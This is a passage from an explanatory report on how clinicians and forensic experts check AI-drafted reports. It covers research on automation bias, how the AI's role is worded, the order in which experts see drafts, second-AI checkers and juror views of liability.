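"I used [product and version] on 3 March to prepare a chronology from 412 pages of hospital records. I checked each entry against the page it cites and read the full records to find anything the chronology had left out. I examined the scans and wrote the interpretation and opinion without AI."

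The other side can test the claim in each of those sentences. A lawyer could ask for the original chronology, find an entry that cites the wrong page, and ask the doctor why the error wasn't caught in the check.

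## Telling reviewers what the AI is for: author, second reader or quality control

The forensic doctor in the ladder case could have used AI differently. She could have written the report herself and asked a model to look for mistakes, or had one model write a draft and a second check it before she read it. The signed report might have looked the same each time, but she would have had different reasons to expect someone or something else to catch an error.

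Quality-control framing means telling people that one party, human or AI, is there to check the other's work. A department does this, perhaps without meaning to, whenever it introduces a tool as "a first draft for you to correct" or "a safety net". The wording is easy to change, so it would be useful to know whether it affects how carefully experts check.

### Who expects someone else to catch the error

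| Arrangement | Who may expect someone else to catch the error | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and the expert checks | The expert, if the drafts have usually been right | The expert signs an error that they would not have made unaided |
| The expert writes and the AI checks | The expert, while writing | The expert writes less carefully, or takes the AI's silence as confirmation |
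| The AI drafts, a second AI checks, and the expert signs | The expert, who now has two systems in front of them | Both systems miss the same error, and the expert looks less closely because the draft has passed a check |

When the AI drafts the report and the expert checks it, the expert is officially the last safeguard. Complacency can still make experts act as if they had been told to rely on someone else. When the AI serves as a second reader or as quality control, it adds a real second check, which gives the expert a better reason to relax.

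Healthcare professionals and AI specialists often seem to prefer AI as the checker. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, contrasts "vigilance dependencies", in which people must keep watching the AI, with "vigilance augmentations", in which the AI helps find people's errors. One interviewee wanted "just a hand to help spot the errors" from AI. These are opinions, and the study did not measure whether using AI this way helps.

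### The nearest evidence on wording

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of quality-control framing with clinicians or forensic experts. Such a test would give every reviewer the same drafts, with the same seeded (deliberately inserted) errors, and vary only the sentence that describes the AI's role. It would need about 300 seeded errors per wording to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, and more if some reviewers are much better than others.

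Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, came closest to testing this. They randomised 105 licensed physicians in China to different statements about responsibility and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. For each of ten written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then change their answer.

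| Responsibility statement | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician has full responsibility | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. The fall with equal responsibility could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Telling physicians that they had full responsibility made no measurable difference, but the groups were small enough that it could have raised or lowered accuracy by 9 points. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI systems that write clinical notes, similarly warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight.

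Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups followed the AI more often than the control group. Only the reminder group became more accurate, so it may have been better at choosing when to follow the advice. But Liu and Wu do not report how often the advice was wrong, so readers cannot calculate what share of the AI's errors physicians caught.

The reminder also depended on the physicians having already recorded a diagnosis, because software cannot otherwise detect that their answer differs from the AI's. An expert who opens a finished draft has usually recorded nothing, so a department would have to change the order of work to add this reminder.

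### Searching as much but finding less

The best-known evidence that people check work less well after a machine has checked it comes from a factory task. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 44 students looked for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others believed a robot had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The researchers asked this second group to find defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks.

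The robot's marks were correct for the first three blocks of 80 pictures. In the fourth block, it missed 5 of the 24 defects. Participants who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five (85%), while those who worked after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

The pictures were blurred except under a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each picture and became faster at a similar rate, from about 25 minutes for the first block to 15 for the third and fourth. A shorter search therefore does not explain the difference between the groups. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention. The Nottingham mammography study had a similar result, in which readers' eye movements changed only a little but they missed many more cancers.

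We cannot tell from this experiment when detection began to fall. The robot had marked every defect in the first three blocks, so the participants working with it had nothing to miss until the fourth. By then, the participants who worked alone had much more practice at finding defects without help, which may explain some of their advantage. The statistical evidence is also modest, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.06.

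The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the wording. Participants who followed the robot received a different instruction, saw a picture of the robot on the screen and saw its marks on the boards, and any of these could have affected them. But they knew their job was to find what the robot had missed and still overlooked a third of it, so just telling a radiologist "you are the quality control" may do little.

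The participants did not notice the problem. Both groups reported trying hard, doing well and feeling responsible. Radiologists may be equally unaware. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 4 of 65 radiologists agreed that they looked less thoroughly after a negative AI result. The survey did not measure how closely they looked, so their answers may be accurate.

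Earlier research on pairs of human checkers suggests that working with a colleague affects how people check more than a description of that colleague does. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews an experiment in which people checked a document someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker was highly reliable, but not if the first checker was less reliable. In another experiment, some inspectors expected to follow a highly experienced colleague, while others knew nothing about the colleague's experience. The colleague found only 66% of the flaws, and the description did not affect how many the inspectors found.

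If this also applies to AI, reviewers might take a notice that "AI can make mistakes" seriously in the first week but ignore it by the third month, after seeing hundreds of correct drafts.

A second check can still help when the second person puts in less effort. In Cymek's 2024 experiment, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs together still found more targets than people who worked alone.

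### Writing for an AI checker

An expert who writes the report and then runs an AI check might write less carefully, but the evidence from human pairs is fairly reassuring. Cymek reviews a study in which first inspectors who knew that a second inspection would follow detected as many flaws as people working alone. One possible reason is that people are embarrassed when a colleague sees their mistakes. Experts may not feel that embarrassment with an AI checker, so the finding may not apply to them.

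Some evidence from clinics is encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that gives clinicians red, yellow or green feedback during real patient visits. Over time, clinicians who used it learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool alerted them. If they had been relying on it to catch their errors, they should have made more of these mistakes over time.

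Clinicians improved on average, but those who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study. The researchers suspect that this group was generally disengaged. Because the tool itself assigned the colours, some of the improvement could also come from clinicians learning to write notes that it would rate well.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides the closest data from the legal field. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a claim, but someone has to check that the claimant's documents meet the requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages, people worked 24% to 34% faster and made fewer mistakes. Most of the improvement came from raising fewer false objections. The study found no sign that they missed more defects, but the documents contained so few defects that some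 comparisons depended on one or two cases. Checking a debtor's address is also a much more clearly defined task than checking a forensic opinion.

A subtler risk is that reviewers use an AI check for reassurance. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians who examine patients for skin cancer described making a decision first and then using AI to confirm it. One said the AI might catch something they had missed, but this "shouldn't be happening" if they had done the first part properly. An AI's agreement is strong evidence for a decision only if the AI would probably have disagreed with a wrong one.

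### Telling radiologists that the AI's results will be kept

A chest X-ray experiment tested a different message, about what would happen to the AI's results. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They worked without AI in the first session. In the later sessions they saw results that supposedly came from AI, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of them wrong.

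Before the sessions with AI, the researchers told the radiologists either that the hospital would keep the results on file or that it would delete them. In the last session, they again said the results would be kept, and a box outlined any suspicious area. The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong results and the five radiologists in the analysis.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI result was "abnormal" |
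|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results had a large effect under every condition, while the message about keeping the results had a small effect. The 6.3-point difference in missed cancers between "kept" and "deleted" was not statistically significant. Only four cancers had a wrong result, so the five radiologists made 20 decisions about them per session, and the difference amounts to about one decision. The difference in unnecessary scans was statistically significant but amounts to about two decisions in 40. The box may have helped, but the radiologists always saw it last, after reading the same X-rays three times.

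The radiologists may have thought it safer to agree with a result on file, and an experiment with mock jurors, reported by AJMC (2026), suggests that jurors do care how a radiologist used AI. But this evidence is far too weak to justify deleting AI drafts, as Draft One does, because that would hide the expert's edits. A department could instead tell its experts that it keeps drafts to study the AI's errors as well as theirs, although nobody has tested whether this makes it easier to disagree with the AI.

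### Confidence and effort

An AI's stated certainty also affects how much effort people put into checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to decide whether statements were true. An AI gave the probability that each statement was true, and participants could search the internet before answering. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 50%.

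Some of that difference could be because the AI gave more confident ratings to easier statements, so the researchers also compared statements with and without the AI's probability shown. Participants who saw it were about 7 seconds faster when the AI rated a statement as more than 75% likely to be true, 4 seconds faster when it gave less than 25%, and only 1 second faster in between. So the AI did save participants effort, mostly when its probability was high or low.

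The participants' accuracy still rose, from 68.9% without the AI's probabilities to 72.3% with them. On statements where the AI was confident, they would have done even better by following it. Less effort is therefore a poor measure of harm when the AI's confidence is accurate. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities to match how often the statements were true, but sentences in an AI draft seldom come with such a probability to show where less checking is safe.

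### Labelling the same text as human or AI

Sánchez reviews an experiment in which wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. This suggests that the label matters less than one might expect. If people relied on AI because they thought machines were especially reliable, hiding or changing the label should change how much they rely on it.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on drafts instead of advice. Researchers edited abstracts for a hypothetical conference. Each abstract came from either an AI or a human, and only some of the editors knew which. Editors who did not know made fewer changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones, often because they found the AI abstracts easier to read. Editors who knew the source changed both kinds by similar amounts, mainly because they changed the human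 abstracts less than the other group did. The label had only minor effects on how they edited the AI abstracts.

An "AI-generated" label is therefore unlikely to make experts edit drafts much more. Hazra and colleagues measured the amount of editing and whether reviewers accepted the result, so we can't tell from their study whether the label makes experts catch more errors.

Labels can also cause resentment if they seem to shift someone else's work onto the reader. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 14 respondents (1.4%) complained about colleagues who sent them unreviewed AI text with a warning attached. One wrote that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" An expert may feel the same about "AI-generated, please verify" at the top of every draft, especially if the department hasn't allowed time to verify it.

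### When a second AI checks the draft

A second AI can help only if it finds errors that the expert would otherwise miss. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this kind of check on clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then asked language models to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs (chance is 50%).

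Prompting the models differently did not help much. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. The paper is a preprint, and its lead author's address is at Composo, an AI company.

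At these rates, the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose 10% of a clinic's notes lack an important fact. About 8% of the notes that the cautious version does not flag would still lack one. A doctor who sees "no problems found" and skips the search for omissions has replaced their own check with one that adds almost nothing.

The two systems can also miss the same finding. If an AI misses the free air on a man's scan and writes "No free air in the abdomen", a second AI that sees only the text has no basis for flagging the error. It needs the images, or at least information that the first system did not use. Chen and colleagues found that their checker for Stanford's patient messages agreed with physicians much more closely when it could retrieve relevant local context.

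An AI checker's thoroughness also depends on how people set it up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked AI-drafted financial briefs by looking up figures in company statements. It caught 32% of seeded errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It also chose to look up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. A hospital that buys an AI check should ask which statements it compares with the source, because a report labelled "checked by AI" may have had only a few of its statements checked.

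One randomised trial suggests that ratings from other models can help physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, and the physicians were not editing drafts.

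### How much slackening a second check can absorb

A second check makes the result worse if the expert becomes less careful and misses more additional errors than the check catches. Suppose an expert working alone catches 80 of every 100 errors. An AI then checks the expert's work and catches 60% of the errors that remain. If the expert is as careful as before, the AI catches 12 of the remaining 20, and together they catch 92.

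If the expert relaxes and catches only 50, the AI catches 30 of the other 50. That leaves 20 errors, as many as the expert would have left alone. In general, if *r* is the expert's catch rate with the AI and *a* is the share of the remaining errors that the AI catches:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − a)

Setting this equal to the expert's rate alone gives the break-even point:

break-even r = 1 − (1 − rate alone) / (1 − a)

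| Share of remaining errors the AI catches | Joint catch rate if the expert stays at 80% | Expert's break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 50% |
| 37% | 87% | 68% |
| 20% | 84% | 75% |
| 0% | 80% | 80% |

An AI that tends to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft might catch only 20% of the errors the expert leaves. The second check is then worthwhile only if the expert still catches more than 75% of errors. Fox and colleagues' better method detected 37% of the notes that had omissions. At that rate, the limit would be about 68%, assuming the method finds omissions the expert misses as easily as any others.

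The circuit-board experiment, in which detection was 22% lower in relative terms for participants who inspected boards after the robot, gives a rough idea of how far people might slacken. The same relative fall would lower our expert's detection rate from 80% to about 62%. With an AI that catches 60% of the errors the expert misses, the joint rate would be 85%, still better than the expert alone. With one that catches 20%, it would be 70%, and the department's reports would be worse than if the expert had worked alone. This is only an illustration, because experts reviewing medical reports could slacken more or less than students inspecting circuit boards.

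The important number is the share of the expert's missed errors that the AI catches. A supplier may report that its checker finds 60% of all errors, but the checker adds little if these are mostly obvious errors that the expert would find too. A department can estimate the relevant share by running the checker on signed reports that it knows still contain errors.

### Choosing the words

None of these wordings has direct evidence from experts reviewing AI drafts. Where the table says "tested", it means on a related task.

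| Wording | Evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "You are fully responsible for this report." | Tested on AI advice by Liu and Wu, with no measurable gain | Use it if the rules require it, but don't count it as a safeguard |
| "You and the AI share responsibility." | Tested on AI advice by Liu and Wu, with possibly lower accuracy | Avoid |
| "Your answer differs from the AI's. You are responsible for deciding which is right." | Liu and Wu tested a similar reminder, and accuracy rose | Promising, if the expert has recorded an answer first |
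| "AI-generated, please verify." | Hazra and colleagues tested the label, which had little effect on edits to AI text; nobody has tested the instruction | Use the label, but say what to verify |
| "A second AI has already checked this draft." | Inferred from the circuit-board and document experiments | Avoid, because it invites the expert to relax without saying what the AI checked |
| "The AI compared drug names and doses with the chart. It did not look for missing information." | Inferred from Fox and colleagues' results | Probably the best way to describe an automated check |

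The last wording lets the expert spend less time on one task and gives a reason to spend more on another. This seems more realistic than asking for equal vigilance everywhere, provided that the AI is good at the task it takes over. It also fits the weaknesses Fox and colleagues found in AI checkers. They note that physicians in an earlier experiment with seeded errors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas the models were much worse at omissions.

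For the man who fell from the ladder, the screen could read: "The AI drafted this report from today's CT scan and the emergency department's request. A second AI compared the text with the request but did not see the scan. Nobody has yet looked for injuries that the draft leaves out."

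## Choosing when the expert sees the draft

A reminder like Liu and Wu's requires the expert to record an answer before seeing the AI's, so a department has to decide both when to show the draft and what to say about it.

For the man who fell from the ladder, the radiologist could work in any of four orders:

1. Draft first. The radiologist opens the scan and the draft together, checks one against the other, edits the text and signs.
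2. Independent first read, then draft. The radiologist examines the whole scan and records the findings under every heading, then opens the draft and settles each difference.
3. Short impression, then draft. The radiologist looks through the scan, answers a few set questions (is there free air, bleeding around the spleen or a spinal fracture?) and then edits the draft.
4. Draft withheld. The radiologist writes the report while the software keeps its draft hidden. The draft appears only if the radiologist asks for it or the software finds that the two disagree.

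| Order | Extra time compared with draft first | Errors it guards against | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft first | None | The expert's own oversights, where the draft is right | False statements the expert accepts, and findings the draft leaves out |
| Independent first read, then draft | Recording a full set of findings and comparing them with the draft | Omissions, and anchoring on the draft's wording | Errors that both make, and correct first answers that the expert gives up |
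| Short impression, then draft | Probably under a minute | Errors about the listed questions | Errors about anything else |
| Draft withheld | Writing the whole report, plus a second look at disagreements | Deference to the draft while it stays hidden | Errors that both make, because they cause no disagreement |

The last two columns mostly contain reasoning about how each order works. Researchers have tested only parts of this reasoning, mainly with diagnoses or predictions rather than drafted reports.

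### AI before or after the clinician

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians AI advice before or after they gave their own answers. The 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the diagnoses and next steps suggested by a customised version of GPT-4 before they answered. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first, using Google and medical references if they wanted. They then pasted these answers into the system, read its analysis and kept or revised their answers.

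The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, up from the 75% that the AI-second group had scored before seeing the AI. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

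These results are weaker evidence against first reads than they seem, because the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unaided score. Any order that made physicians lean on the AI would tend to raise their scores, even if they also accepted more of its errors. Everett and colleagues do not report how the groups compared on cases where the AI was wrong, so we can learn little from the trial about how often physicians caught the AI's errors. After the AI-second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

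The nearest evidence on wrong answers comes from an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which members of the public did better when they judged a case before seeing the AI's wrong verdict. Seeing the verdict first helped when the AI was right. The best order therefore depends partly on how often the AI is right and on whether the expert would have avoided its errors.

The order affected the AI as well. Everett and colleagues had told the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it received the case and the answers together. They checked a random sample of 29 cases from each group. The AI's own analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases, where the system had not received the physician's answers. The difference is very large, although the analysis was not planned in advance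 and the sample is small.

A department that wants an independent first read therefore has to keep the AI independent too. The software should finish and store its draft before it receives the expert's findings. Otherwise, a radiologist who overlooks a fracture may receive a draft that omits it because the software relied on those findings, and take the agreement as confirmation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

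Even an expert with a sound first opinion can combine it badly with the AI's. In the economics working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the pooled judgement of five chest specialists.

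The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average and slowed their work by about 4%. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%.

The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. They did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form:

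log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image.

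Here is an invented example of that double counting. One patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 40%. That estimate alone would raise the odds of the condition sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence multiplies their own odds of 1:1 by six and arrives at 86%. Giving the AI half the weight (*b* = 0.5) still produces 71%. But if the AI's estimate was based only on that shadow, it added no new information, and the radiologist should have stayed at about 50%.

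Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's prediction may not eliminate double counting. In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists did this for 50 patients. The main analysis of double counting combines their answers with those of radiologists who saw the same patients again at least two weeks later, so we cannot tell whether recording an answer just beforehand reduced double counting.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually assign a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better than radiologists who used it when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but radiologists did better without it when its prediction was uncertain. The researchers estimate that the best allocation would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save about $5 of the roughly $10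 that a radiologist's reading costs per patient. If missing a condition does enough harm, radiologists would read about half of the cases, mostly without the AI.

A hospital that needs an expert's signature on every report cannot give cases to the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, and they analysed one condition at a time, whereas a draft covers dozens. A hospital could still follow the other half of their advice and withhold the AI's findings where its confidence is low, perhaps by leaving individual headings in the draft blank.

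*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar approach with physicians and other clinicians. The following results are for cases where the AI's prediction was inaccurate:

| | Correct diagnoses | False positives | Missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 63% | 28% | 39% |
| Clinician with AI | 53% | 44% | 44% |
| Clinician with unreliable predictions withheld | 62% | 21% | 46% |

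Withholding the AI's predictions restored the clinicians' accuracy, but the clinicians raised fewer false alarms and missed more diagnoses than when they worked alone. The confidence intervals for missed diagnoses overlap widely, so the rise in this group of cases could be due to chance. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that there was little to find. If so, a blank heading in a draft should carry a note such as "The AI has not assessed the spine."

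Withholding the whole draft until there is a disagreement works best where a service already pays for two readers. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a service for photographs of the back of the eye in which AI replaces one of the two human readers and an arbitrator settles disagreements. Specialists had much less to read, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings. A hidden draft would save no writing time for a radiologist who normally reports alone.

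The number of disagreements would also matter. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, radiologists disagreed with one another in 1% to 3% of cases in studies with an ordinary mix of X-rays. If the AI disagreed with them at the same rate, a department would reopen 10 to 30 of every 1,000 reports. Software that treated every difference in wording as a disagreement would reopen far more, and radiologists might soon start dismissing its alerts.

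### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a formal procedure for recording a view before seeing something that might bias it. Under linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, a fingerprint examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then receives the remaining information in a planned order, and may revise the original analysis only within limits and must document any change. Dror and Jeff Kukucka later extended the approach from comparisons to other forensic decisions.

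The procedure is meant to prevent errors like the one the FBI made in 2004, when it wrongly matched the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to one connected with the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that some of the features the examiners found in the Madrid print were not really there, and that seeing Mayfield's print had led the examiners to find them.

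Fingerprint examiners often change their analysis of a print after seeing the one they are comparing it with. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) asked 170 examiners to mark a print's features before and during the comparison. When the examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features about 90% of the time. Many of these changes may have been legitimate, since a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one, but they could be detected only because the original analysis had been recorded.

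This research, like Dror's experiment with shuffled fingerprint lists, supports the reason for the procedure. There is less evidence that the procedure makes conclusions more accurate, and apparently nobody has tested it with AI drafts.

In the ladder case, the forensic doctor could apply it as follows:

1. Examine the photographs and scans without reading either account of what happened, and record the injuries.
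2. Read the man's account and the neighbour's, and record a preliminary opinion on how well the injuries fit each.
3. Open the AI draft and compare it with both records.
4. Note every change to the findings or the opinion, with the reason for it.

The AI should receive information in a similar order. If a model reads the neighbour's accusation before it describes the photographs, it may write "defensive injuries" where it would otherwise have written "bruises on the forearms". The laboratory could have the model draft the findings from the images alone and produce the chronology separately.

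Clinical history made the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment more accurate, so it usually seems better to give the doctor relevant background late than to withhold it. A strict limit on revisions also seems unwise, because the draft may include a real fracture that the doctor missed. Requiring a written reason for each revision would let the doctor add the fracture and still leave a record for the court.

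Such a record also helps to show how many errors the AI caused. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 120 diagnoses after seeing a wrong AI prediction, and 93 of their final diagnoses matched it. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. The other 12 had changed from correct to incorrect, so counting all 93 as automation bias could greatly overstate it.

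Twelve overturned diagnoses is still a lot. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been correct without AI, so the wrong predictions overturned at least three in ten of the correct ones. A department could not have calculated either figure without the unassisted diagnoses for comparison.

### The time cost of a first read

A radiologist who records findings under every heading before opening the draft has more or less written the report, which could use up all the time the draft saves. At Northwestern, that saving was about 29 seconds per X-ray. Nor is a saving guaranteed. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled three trials that measured time and found no overall difference in time between clinicians who used a language model and those who did not, although the estimate was very uncertain.

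An expert has to examine the evidence whether they see the draft before or after. Examining it first mainly adds the time needed to record findings and compare them with the draft. If a department finds that looking at the scan first eliminates all the time the AI draft saved, some of that time was probably saved by looking at the scan less.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-second group took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. The difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds, or 15%, when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Before seeing the AI's analysis, the AI-second group had to write out three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps, which is much more than a short impression would require.

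For X-rays, a 15-second impression would use up about half of the time saved at Northwestern. For CT, where the estimated saving was 5.7 minutes per report, a 30-second impression would use up less than a tenth.

Recording an impression before seeing the draft helps experts catch errors only on the questions the impression covers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80 of 1,000 drafts contain a consequential error and that experts who start with the draft catch 65% of these errors. Suppose also that half of the errors concern questions the impression covers, and that recording an answer beforehand raises the catch rate for those errors to 85%. These numbers are invented.

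| Order | Caught among 40 listed errors | Caught among 40 other errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft first | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Short impression, then draft | 34 | 26 | 20 |
| Independent first read, then draft | 34 | 34 | 12 |

Here the short impression gives half the benefit of a full first read in a fraction of the time. If the list covered 60 of the 80 errors, only 16 would remain. A department should therefore base the questions on errors its own experts have missed, and keep the list short enough that people answer the questions properly.

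The compromise could fail in three ways. Experts in a hurry may answer "no" to every question before they have looked. Concentrating on the listed findings could also make them less likely to notice anything else, which would push the catch rate for the other 40 errors below 65%. And an expert who has just recorded "no fracture" may defend that answer against a correct draft. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, which makes this last failure plausible.

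For that reason, experts should be able to answer "unsure", and the software should lock their impression before it shows them the draft. Nobody appears to have tested short impressions with AI-drafted reports, but for now they seem a reasonable default for urgent or dangerous findings. A forensic opinion justifies a full read before the expert sees the draft, because the expert may have to defend their reasoning in court. Seeing the draft first may be better where drafts are clearly more accurate than the experts and a missed error would do little harm.

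### How mock jurors judge the order of reading

The order of reading can also matter if a patient sues. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented 282 people with a fictional lawsuit in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study that Nature Health published in March 2026. In the case, a 50-year-old with possible stroke symptoms had a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

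Participants were randomly assigned to one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) after a single read and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double read, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

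The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were responding to how the radiologist had worked. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the double-read figure was close to the one for radiologists who had not used AI. The experiment did not test whether reading twice makes radiologists more accurate. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that reading twice will reduce anchoring and automation bias.

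In November 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on mock jurors' verdicts about doctors who had overruled an AI. When the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was a lung cancer. Both figures were lower when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate.

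The figures come from a paper in NEJM AI and appear to belong to a 2025 study by Bernstein's group, so they are probably not a new finding. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned members of the public to one of five versions of a case. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

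These results could push a reviewer towards accepting whatever the AI wrote. Suppose a draft says "possible small bleed" and the radiologist thinks it is an artefact. If the radiologist wrongly deletes the sentence, the deleted words may appear in court, whereas wrongly keeping it may lead to an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to result in a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. False alarms can also do serious harm, because a stroke patient wrongly reported to have a bleed might not get t-PA.

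Radiologists are also under pressure to accept a draft that reports no abnormality. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist whose mistake matched the AI's, so a radiologist who signs a false "No bleeding" has some protection from blame. In both cases, the pressure is strongest when the radiologist is unsure, which is when careful checking matters most.

The experiments give no reason to think that jurors would punish a doctor for correctly overruling the AI, because in every scenario the doctor had missed something and a patient had been harmed as a result. The participants also answered individually online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to real verdicts, though doctors may still respond to the headline.

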